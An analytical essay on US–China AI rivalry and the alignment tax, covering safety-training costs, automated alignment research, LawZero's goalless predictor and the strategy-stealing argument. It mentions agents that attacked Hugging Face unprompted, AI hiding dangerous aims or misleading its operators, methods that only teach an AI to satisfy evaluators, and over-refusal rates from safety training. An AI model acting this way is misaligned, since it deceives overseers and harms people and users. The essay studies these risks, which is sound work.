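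Whether seven months is a comfortable lead depends on what safety costs. For a leader seven months ahead, the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, with the alignment tax added, gives these safety levels:

| Time that full safety takes | Safety at enmity 0.5 | Safety at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 1 |
| 12 months | 1 | 0.58 |
| 24 months | 0.58 | 0.29 |

The leader in the example of the two states would have time for the four months of testing at any level of enmity. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes that slowing down would give alignment research an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. If full safety takes that long, a leader that regards its rival's success as a disaster has time for only part of the work.

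The table assumes that China would keep advancing at the same speed while the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk disputes this. If American companies held each new model back for six more months of testing, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the gap might hardly change. A limit that halved American developers' computing power would shorten their 13-month lead by only about three months, if each doubling of computing power adds the same number of months. Their 16-fold advantage is four doublings, each adding a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate AI by itself without losing the lead.

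This conclusion depends on China continuing to learn from American models, which American companies are trying to prevent. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If such defences hold, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would also do less to slow China. ChinaTalk doubts they will hold completely. When a model writes software, for example, its user can see each step and train another model on it.

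The American lead in computing power also depends on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Brundage and Werner thought the controls had slowed China's progress but could only delay its development of very powerful AI. They argued that China has plenty of skilled engineers and that the United States cannot keep computing power from it forever. They also believed that Chinese researchers had learned from scarcity to do more with fewer chips. ChinaTalk doubts that this efficiency closes the gap, since American developers can run more experiments and soon learn of Chinese inventions.

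Two decisions by the Trump administration suggest that trade and domestic politics sometimes outweigh the race. Trump has reversed limits on selling advanced chips to China, which, as Kelly and Feng point out, fits badly with wanting to beat it. His administration also barred Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, from government work as a security risk, though a federal judge later ruled the move illegal, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*.

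### When rivalry is the stated reason

American politicians have often cited China when opposing rules on AI. In November 2025 Trump warned that China could "easily catch" the United States if each American state regulated AI in its own way, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). A month later he signed an order directing the justice department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked his adviser David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". But he accepted that some guardrails were needed, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*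 (2026).

These statements show that rivalry is a popular argument, but not that it decided anything. Trump also thinks the danger is small. When Douthat reminded him that heads of AI companies speak of a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity, Trump replied that China would have the technology anyway, and that the risk was manageable and less real than people said. In September he had called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Someone who believes this has little reason to regulate AI even without competition from China. To see the effect of rivalry alone, we need an example of a decision-maker who believes in the danger but gives way to competition anyway.

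Anthropic comes closer to that. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's leaders say that the risks are serious, so disbelief in them cannot explain the change. The change is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, but weaker evidence about competition with China, because Anthropic's closest competitors include American companies such as OpenAI.

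Trump's position has softened a little. He told CBS that he would work with Democrats on safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he claimed had none. But China has just revised its national framework on AI safety, although much of it consists of recommendations. Lautier remarks that Trump accepts only guardrails that nobody has written yet.

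The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September, fits this pattern. The Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc*, points out that the accord sets no consequences for companies that break it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits it with encouraging steps similar to those he proposes. The US government would not have sponsored the accord if it believed all safety work would hand victory to China, but it would probably have wanted penalties if it took the danger as seriously as Amodei does.

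There is less evidence about how rivalry affects safety decisions in China. Chinese companies release models quickly, which may mean that they test less, but they could be hurrying because of competition with the United States or with one another.

### Rivalry between companies

In his September essay, Amodei blames commercial incentives, not China, for making a race to the bottom more likely. He argues for slowing down now because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

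His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported slowing down, though OhmyNews notes that neither Altman nor Musk publicly endorsed the measures against China that the essay proposes.

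In August, before the essay, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. It did so without a treaty with China or a law that bound its competitors. Sacks concluded that companies worried about their models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suggested that these companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. But a company that can pause alone for two weeks may not be able to do so for a year.

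Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but does not trust the industry to police itself. He describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic in front and preparing to go public. In November Amodei answered part of this criticism by proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the overall pace of development and the use of AI to build better AI.

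Amodei also believes that competition can improve safety. He describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic adopts a good practice, and recruits who choose Anthropic because of it tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, and he admits that there is also real commercial pressure in the other direction.

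If the main race is between American companies, the US government could restrain it with a law that bound them all. Rivalry with China can lower safety indirectly by limiting how strict such a law can be. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Amodei's view that the American lead over China constrains how far democracies can slow down. To protect that lead, he wants tighter controls on chips, better safeguards against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

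Critics say that companies have exaggerated the rivalry for this purpose. Transformer traces the argument back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America had to win "the AI War". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. Transformer grants that some people who make the argument believe it.

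The argument can also support more regulation. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic uses it to support keeping American chips out of Chinese hands, a policy that would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using talk of safety to disguise a plan to contain China. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, has urged the United States to develop AI as quickly as possible. Nearly everyone in this debate has something to gain from it, so their motives are a poor guide to whether China would overtake a more careful United States.

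The size of the lead is a better guide. A testing rule that delayed American companies by one month would leave six months of the seven-month lead, even if Chinese companies did not slow down. Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against such a rule, but a much stronger one against the United States slowing down alone for a year or two, which could erase the whole lead if China kept its pace.

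## What makes a safe AI competitive, and what safety costs today

How much safety a state can add without losing its lead depends on the alignment tax, which could in principle be anything from zero to total. If the tax is zero, an aligned AI is as capable, cheap and quick to build as an unaligned one, and nobody has a reason to choose the unaligned one. If it is total, aligning an AI makes it useless, and a state has to choose between an unaligned AI and none. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

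Any alignment tax is relative to some alternative, so Christiano picks a specific design that he thinks would be powerful but unsafe, and uses it as a benchmark that safe designs should nearly match. One benchmark, which he described in 2018, adapts the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. The AI searches through possible sequences of actions, predicts what people would see after each one, and picks the sequence that it expects human judges to score highest. Christiano thinks such a system could plausibly outcompete people, but that it would be dangerous. The judges see only a narrow view of the results, and a powerful enough search will find ways to make that view look good even when the actual results are bad.

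### Performance, cost and date

An AI can match a benchmark in one respect and fall short in another. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo 2020) separates performance (how well a system does the tasks that matter), cost (how cheaply its owner can build and run it) and date (how soon the owner can have it). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger 2020) uses two tests. A training method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing its whole lead. The finished system is performance-competitive if it could do the work that people want AGI to do. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into lost performance, extra development effort and extra time before release.

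| Possible shortfall | Kokotajlo | Hubinger | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does its tasks less well | Performance | Performance | Performance tax |
| It costs more to run | Cost | Performance, if the cost rules out a use | Performance tax, measured as extra computing |
| It costs more to build | Cost | Training | Development tax |
| It arrives later | Date | Training | Time-to-deployment tax |

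Kokotajlo imagines two projects competing to build AI in a world where the first system past a certain level improves so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage. One project's system is twice as capable as the other's and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, so the slower project loses. If AI instead spread through the economy over several decades, the 100-day delay would hardly matter and the better, cheaper system would win.

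Kokotajlo also describes a decade of mostly cold conflict between a few powerful factions, which is closer to the rivalry between the United States and China. In that world the cleverest strategy wins, so each side wants the most capable AI advisers it can get and cares much less about their price. One proposal for safe AI is to build systems that avoid having a big impact on the world. Kokotajlo thinks such a system would be cheap and fairly quick to build, and might do well in an ordinary economy. But it would make a poor adviser to a world leader, because good advice at that level has a big impact.

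Hubinger's training test is useful for a state that is ahead, because it compares the delay a method causes with the size of the lead. A delay of 100 days would use up almost half of a seven-month lead but would be trivial for a state five years ahead, so a method can be competitive for one country and not for another.

### What safety training does to performance

Researchers usually measure the performance tax by testing a model before and after alignment training. Leike prefers to convert the loss into computing power. If the aligned model needs T% more computing to match the unaligned one, the tax is T%. If it must write two answers and keep the better one to do so, it does twice the work and the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the extra work is 3 × 10% = 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case, but that counts the first answer as extra.)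 This measure is useful because a buyer can put a price on it. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch.

Research on the alignment tax goes back to a 2021 study by Amanda Askell and colleagues, which considered whether aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. In 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. According to Leike, this training lowered the model's scores on some tests of question answering and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text.

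For most uses, the training made the model better. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Leike counts this as a negative tax, and explains that raw models are hard to use because they aren't trained to help. So a company would have had good commercial reasons to train InstructGPT even if it cared nothing about safety.

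Newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and safety training can badly damage that reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Putting a short fixed thought before each refusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it halved the model's average score on three math and science tests to 32%, below the 41% it had scored before it was trained to reason at length. Putting a long chain of reasoning before each refusal did much less damage, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the safety test questions.

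Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the safety tax came from the source of the training examples. People or other models usually wrote them, so the training pushed a model away from its own way of reasoning as well as towards refusal. The researchers had a smaller model rewrite the examples in its own words and then trained it on the result, which preserved most of its reasoning ability. They also found that as few as ten examples could make the model refuse effectively. They think safety training may mainly activate knowledge the model already has, which would be a reason to expect a low safety tax.

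Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training itself. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, and a step that makes the model safer may make it reason worse. On a map where going north improves reasoning, if the best step for safety goes three units east and one unit south, their method goes only the three units east. The safety training then does no direct harm to reasoning. Some loss can still build up because the steps are not infinitely small, but they prove an upper limit on it.

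| Study and model size | Safety training | Average test score, before and after | Unsafe answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 32 billion | Short fixed refusals | 63.4 → 32.5 | 60% → 1% |
| Huang and colleagues, 32 billion | Refusals after long reasoning | 63.4 → 56.3 | 60% → 31% |
| Xie and colleagues, 7 billion | Short fixed refusals | 57.8 → 18.5 | 62% → under 1% |
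| Xie and colleagues, 7 billion | The same refusals in the model's own words | 57.8 → 48.7 | 62% → 4% |
| Sun and colleagues, 7 billion | Steps that spare reasoning | 65.5 → 64.8 | 48% → 1% |

The three teams used different tests, so scores are comparable only within a study. Still, the large losses in the table seem to have come from crude training, and better methods seem to avoid most of them. Sun and colleagues also tried two standard forms of reinforcement learning, which reward the model for safe answers, and these lowered the same 7-billion-parameter model's score by only three to four points. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the best remedies still left a slight loss.

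But the reasoning tests could not detect part of the tax, which now took the form of refusing harmless requests. Before safety training, the model in the last row wrongly refused 5% of a set of harmless requests, and afterwards it refused 48%. Sun and colleagues then added harmless examples to the training, which lowered this to 22% but raised unsafe answers from 1% to 4%. The score of 64.8 seems to belong to the version that refused 48%, because its safety results match that version's exactly. The harmless requests in the set tend to resemble harmful ones, so the model would refuse much less often in ordinary use, but refusing a legitimate request is still a performance tax. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though the products also differed in other ways.

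The method also worked on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3, while the share of cases in which its reasoning handled a risk properly rose from 38% to 73%. Most of the team work at Chinese universities and companies, and a Chinese national science programme helped fund them. So whatever their government thinks about a race, Chinese researchers are also trying to reduce how much capability a model loses when it is made safer.

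All these studies measure whether a model refuses harmful requests from the public, which is only a small part of whether an AI reliably tries to do what its principals intend. A military might not want its AI to refuse requests for weapon designs at all. It would have more to fear from an AI that misled it about whether a design worked, and refusal tests would not reveal that.

### What alignment costs to develop

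Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. His estimate included software, computing, researchers' time and the people who wrote and compared sample answers. He thought most of these costs would be the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. If so, work that adds 10% to the cost of one model adds only 1% to the cost of a model ten times as expensive, so the richest developers pay the smallest percentage.

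The computing can be cheap. Each training run by Huang and colleagues took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, though Sun and colleagues needed 1,024 chips for DeepSeek-R1. Skilled people are harder to find. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them.

AI may be able to do some of this work. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* tested AI agents on ten known failures, such as deception, flattery and following malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, and received a score. It then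 tried again, with access to what the other agents had learned.

The researchers scored each method on three to five tests by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original behaviour and perfect behaviour. They averaged the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero. This stopped agents from succeeding by solving only the easiest test. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

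For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further checks kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

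Each agent cost about $4 an hour in fees for the model it ran on, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, while a researcher who used all eight hours cost $1,200. The $130 excludes the cost of the chips that trained the small models and of the agents that searched the literature beforehand.

The comparison favours the agents in other ways too. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

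The study also doesn't show that the fixes left the models' general ability intact. A method failed the check on general ability only if the trained model's whole margin of error lay below the original model's score, so a modest loss could pass. Most of the experiments used models with two to seven billion parameters, far smaller than the most capable ones. In longer runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. But Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a developer might well want to do. Another version of the study has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

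Anthropic has published the software that coordinates the agents, so other developers can use it to align their own models, which could lower the alignment tax for rivals too. Leike argues that developers should share alignment research freely, since everyone benefits when AI is better aligned. The argument also applies between hostile states when the danger is loss of control, because that threatens both of them. It is weaker for methods that make an AI better at carrying out a hostile government's orders.

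### What alignment costs in time

Extra money does not always save time, because many steps in alignment have to happen in order. To train a model like InstructGPT, developers first collect requests and sample answers and train the model on them. They then collect people's comparisons of different answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, use that second model to train the first one further, and test the result. According to Leike, this took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing software and data.

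A country with a seven-month lead would still be ahead after a three-month delay, but not after a nine-month one. Only part of such a delay is a tax, meaning additional time that safety requires. Even a developer with no interest in safety would have taken most of the same steps, because they turned a raw model into one that customers wanted. Developers rarely report the additional time separately.

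OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 is a clearer example, because the company stopped work that it would otherwise have continued. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and the pause may have delayed the finished product by less than that, since some training continued. Amodei wants much longer, an extra year or two, for alignment research. His figure is an estimate of how long researchers need to solve problems that they don't yet know how to solve, whereas OpenAI was dealing with an immediate concern about particular models.

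Automated research could shorten the longer delay, but the agents in Anthropic's study could try so many ideas because each experiment took half an hour on a small model. Experiments on the largest models take much longer, and developers can't be sure a fix works on those models until they try it.

### A predictor without goals

Some researchers want to build AI differently instead of repairing what current methods produce. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, announced a nonprofit organisation to develop what he calls Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. He compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. Such an AI might struggle to compete, because even if it were excellent at answering questions, it might be unable to replace an AI that acts.

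LawZero published a formal safety case in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor whose training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The predictor can then learn from human writing by explaining why people wrote it, without adopting their aims. It is trained to estimate the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to a statement after seeing all the data. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. This excludes reinforcement learning towards future outcomes, a common way to make AI agents effective. Separate code, which people can inspect, determines how each prediction is used, and a guardrail withholds any answer predicted to raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

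The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, we group all the predictors that training could start from by how closely they match the ideal probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can directly compute the real ones in practice.

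They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would need many wrong answers that all serve the same end. In their example, the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users through 100 bad turns each, it would have to misjudge 10,000 turns in the dangerous direction. If each error independently had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all of them would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence, and real errors would probably not be independent, since one false belief about what harms people could produce thousands of them. They argue that C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the results of its answers, and so does not steer it toward the dangerous ones.

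LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that accuracy and safety do not trade off, because the honesty that makes the predictor useful also makes deception unlikely. The alignment tax would then be zero, except that an owner also has to pay for the accuracy. The formal claims about accuracy describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit, and Bengio and colleagues leave the problem of efficiently approximating the ideal probabilities to future work.

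The design also has drawbacks. Developers would have to convert an enormous amount of text into labelled claims and facts, and the safety case specifies what this process must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. For difficult questions, the predictor averages over several possible explanations, which takes more computing than giving a single direct answer. An answer that the guardrail withholds is no use to the person who asked. Nobody can say how large these drawbacks are until LawZero has built a full-scale version.

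Even an accurate predictor that took little compute would leave open how to act on its predictions. Hubinger examined a similar proposal called microscope AI, in which people train a predictor and study its insides to learn what it knows. He expected the predictor to be competitive to train, though extracting its knowledge might take a lot of work. He was much less sure that it would perform competitively, because people would still have to make every decision. That is practical for a few important decisions, such as those of a chief executive, but not for large numbers of small ones.

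The same division applies to a government. A president could use a good predictor to estimate how a rival would probably respond to new sanctions, and could take a day to think about it. But a team defending a power grid against thousands of automated attacks can't have a person decide how to respond to each one. An AI that only answers questions also can't write and test software by itself for days, which Chinese and American companies both want their models to do.

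One solution is to turn the predictor into an agent. Ordinary code could list possible actions, get the predictor's estimate of what each would lead to, and carry out the best. The goal would then be in the code, where people could read it. But the formal safety argument covers only the predictor, which may be uncompetitive at acting. Agents built on it could compete, but they still need a safety argument of their own. LawZero is now working on such agents.

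Another solution is to use the predictor as a guardrail for an agent that isn't fully trusted. The agent proposes actions, and the predictor blocks those that look harmful. This keeps most of the agent's abilities but adds a check to every action. If the check took as much computing as the action, the tax by Leike's measure would be 100%. The guardrail also depends on inaction being safe, and Bengio and colleagues say that situations where it is risky need separate analysis. Defence against a missile attack is one such situation. A military might therefore accept the guardrail for planning but refuse it for the systems where a mistake could do the most damage.

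### When the AI is more capable than its makers

Today's tax is a poor guide to the tax on far more capable systems, which could be higher or lower. Leike gives a reason for optimism. An AI that does alignment research does not have to compete for customers, so developers can use a safe one even if it is very inefficient. Suppose that aligning a new model would cost 1% of its development budget if an untaxed AI did the research. A 1,000% tax would add another 10% of the budget, bringing the total to 11%. Leike thought a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax might be acceptable for this research. But this works only if the new model's tax is not much higher than its predecessor's. Otherwise the taxes compound with each generation.

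Leike also expected the methods behind InstructGPT to stop working at some point, because they depend on people judging which answers are better, and a more capable model will do work that people struggle to judge. Developers would then have to build new tools that let other AIs help with the judging. The drop from nine months to three came from reusing old tools, so it may not happen again when new ones are needed. He thought developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment falls behind, and he expected coordinating this to be very difficult.

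Anthropic's automated researchers have a similar limitation. They could make progress because each failure had tests that showed whether a fix worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research without such tests could go wrong even if the AI researchers are not sabotaging it. Much of alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check. AI researchers could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers could then release an unaligned system, confident that it was aligned.

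That would also make the alignment tax hard to measure. One training method might align an AI, while a cheaper one only taught it to satisfy its evaluators, which is the flaw Christiano saw in his benchmark. If the evaluators could not tell the difference, the cheaper method would seem to have the lower alignment tax, even though it had not produced an aligned AI. A government comparing the two by price and test results would choose the cheaper one without knowing that it had sacrificed safety.

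## Whether competitive safe AI would stop the cutting of corners

Christiano argues for competitive alignment because, if careful methods make an AI weaker or slower to build, the strongest AI will belong to whoever accepts the most risk. Methods with these drawbacks are therefore usable only if every serious competitor agrees to use them.

The two remaining routes to safety are reducing the alignment tax and agreeing to accept it. Christiano thinks society would eventually accept some tax in exchange for reliable alignment, but that a higher tax makes agreement harder.

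He therefore sets researchers a very demanding standard, which is that the share of resources spent on alignment should shrink towards zero as AI becomes more powerful. For example, alignment might take 5% of the budget of a billion-dollar system but only 1% of the budget of a hundred-billion-dollar one. One of his reasons is that it is easy to see whether a method sacrifices anything but very hard to predict how much, so a researcher who accepts a sacrifice that seems small may be accepting a large one.

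Christiano also told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, why worry alone might not stop people from using unsafe AI. If AI is a very efficient way to get things done and no alternative is nearly as efficient, people who dislike its effects have no good way to opt out. A competitive safe AI would give them a good alternative.

### Copying an unaligned AI's strategy

A stronger version of this hope covers the case where somebody builds an unaligned AI anyway. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. He cites Jessica Taylor's argument that if people split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, the situation is symmetrical. All hundred parties should then finish with equal shares, so people would keep about 99% of the future.

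The strategy-stealing assumption is that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI of similar strength would use to gain lasting influence. The name comes from a game theory proof in which the first player in certain games uses the second player's supposed winning strategy.

The alignment tax matters because it reduces what careful people get from their resources. Suppose a careful state and a careless one each hold half the world's computing power, and influence is proportional to the useful work they get from it. With no tax, the careful state has half the influence. If safety halves the work its AI does, the careful state gets 25 units of work to the careless state's 50, and its share of influence falls to a third.

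Even with no alignment tax, the symmetry between aligned and unaligned AI could fail. An unaligned AI might pursue something easy to measure, while people want things that are hard to specify, and training may produce AI that is better at pursuing easily measured goals. An aligned AI that follows its owner's immediate wishes might also plan less for the long run. Christiano answers that owners can ask for flexible influence, such as money and secure control of a company, and decide later what to do with it. But copying an unaligned AI's strategy would not protect people from an attack that kills them.

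### Five premises

The hope that competitive safe AI would end the race to the bottom rests on five premises:

1. States cut safety because it costs them position against rivals.
2. Developers can build a safe AI with a negligible alignment tax.
3. A state can recognise that the AI is safe before using it.
4. Its rival can adopt the safe design too, and will.
5. Neither state spends the savings on more speed or more dangerous uses.

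### Other reasons to skip a test

The idea that competition lowers safety is well supported. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), countries may have to trade safety against progress in AI, particularly if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures.

UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms may race even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

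But competition is not the only reason to neglect safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have little incentive to prevent harms that are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace. This would be true even of a company with no competitors. A state is in a similar position when its AI endangers foreigners.

Politics also matters. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats lost usefulness as an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but says it may explain less than half of that feasibility. A general staff might refuse a test that wouldn't make its system any less useful, because it would have to show the system to outsiders.

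The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives a small hint in the same direction. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round, before seeing any of their opponent's moves, were more likely to choose it later. This link was only marginally significant in the most detailed analysis, and some of these players may have expected an aggressive opponent.

A lower alignment tax would also weaken some of these other obstacles, since a law requiring a cheap test would face less opposition than one requiring an expensive test. But governments that do not believe in the danger would still have no reason to pass such a law.

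### What a negligible tax would have to cover

The small performance losses in recent studies come mostly from teaching models to refuse harmful requests. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that making an AI safe enough to sell could take much less work than removing any hidden risk of catastrophe. Customers pay for AI that is safe enough to sell, so the alignment tax on that kind of safety is low or even negative. Removing hidden risks could have a much higher tax that current studies don't measure.

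Christiano responds to such doubts by saying that he has not yet seen a fundamental obstacle to competitive alignment, and that finding one would itself be useful. This is a good reason to do the research, but a government can't plan on it succeeding.

A safety measure can also be expensive without weakening a developer's competitive position. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company and compares two sources of extra computing power for safety. Taking it from capability research delays every advance, while taking it from customers reduces their service but keeps advances on schedule. In the model, giving up services worth about two months of what customers normally receive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting estimate.

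In a real market, some of those customers would leave for a competitor. But a government that cared about its position against a foreign rival could compensate the company, spending public money to avoid a strategic loss.

However, a richer state can't avoid the tax by spending more if safety needs time more than computing power. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning depends only on time and that the other half responds weakly to computing power, so quadrupling the computing power makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. In his separate model of three racing companies, making each one devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, while a common limit on speed would bring it below 10%.

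### Choosing between designs that look alike

A low alignment tax does not help a state that cannot tell which design is safe. Suppose a government has two training methods and knows that exactly one of them produces an aligned AI. Both pass every test it has, so it gives each a 50% chance of being the one that works. It values an aligned AI at full performance at 100 and an unaligned one at zero. Method A reduces performance by 5%, and method B does not reduce it at all.

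A is worth 0.5 × 95 = 47.5 and B is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the government chooses B. If researchers cut A's tax to 1%, A is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, and the government still chooses B.

Now suppose a better test makes the government 90% sure that A is the aligned one. At the original 5% tax, A is worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 and B is worth 10. The government would choose A even at a 50% tax, which would reduce A's value to 45. In this example, better evidence improves safety far more than a lower tax does.

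Such evidence will be hard to get. Developers can train away bad behaviour they see, but Karnofsky warns that this might teach an AI to hide dangerous aims until people can no longer stop it. An AI's good behaviour while people are in control may reveal little about how it would behave afterwards. Christiano therefore wants researchers to argue why a method would hold up under the worst conditions, instead of testing whether it seems to work. LawZero's safety case for its predictor is an attempt at such an argument, though it covers a system nobody has yet built at full scale.

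Rival governments would also have to interpret the evidence in roughly the same way. If ten governments see the same test results and nine are alarmed, the tenth may press ahead. A reader commenting on *notes on risk compensation*, an essay about how people respond to safety improvements, argues that much technical safety work is valuable because it gives people a shared understanding of the danger. That benefit does not depend on lowering the alignment tax.

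### Sharing safe methods with a rival

Even if a careful state has a safety method that puts it at no disadvantage, its rival's AI may still cause a disaster. Suppose the careful state's AI has a 99% chance of avoiding disaster, the rival's has a 70% chance, and the two fail independently. The chance that both avoid disaster is then about 69%, and perfecting the careful state's AI would raise it only to 70%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the rival, so the careful state has a reason to give the method away.

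States have shared safety technology with rivals before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), this was possible because both sides plainly gained from preventing an accident and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

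Alignment methods are harder to separate from the technology they protect. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind InstructGPT. This technique made models more useful as well as better behaved. Sharing such a method could advance AI everywhere or help the rival catch up. Joint work could also expose secrets, since testing whether a model can help design biological weapons draws on sensitive knowledge. A hostile partner could plant a hidden weakness in shared software.

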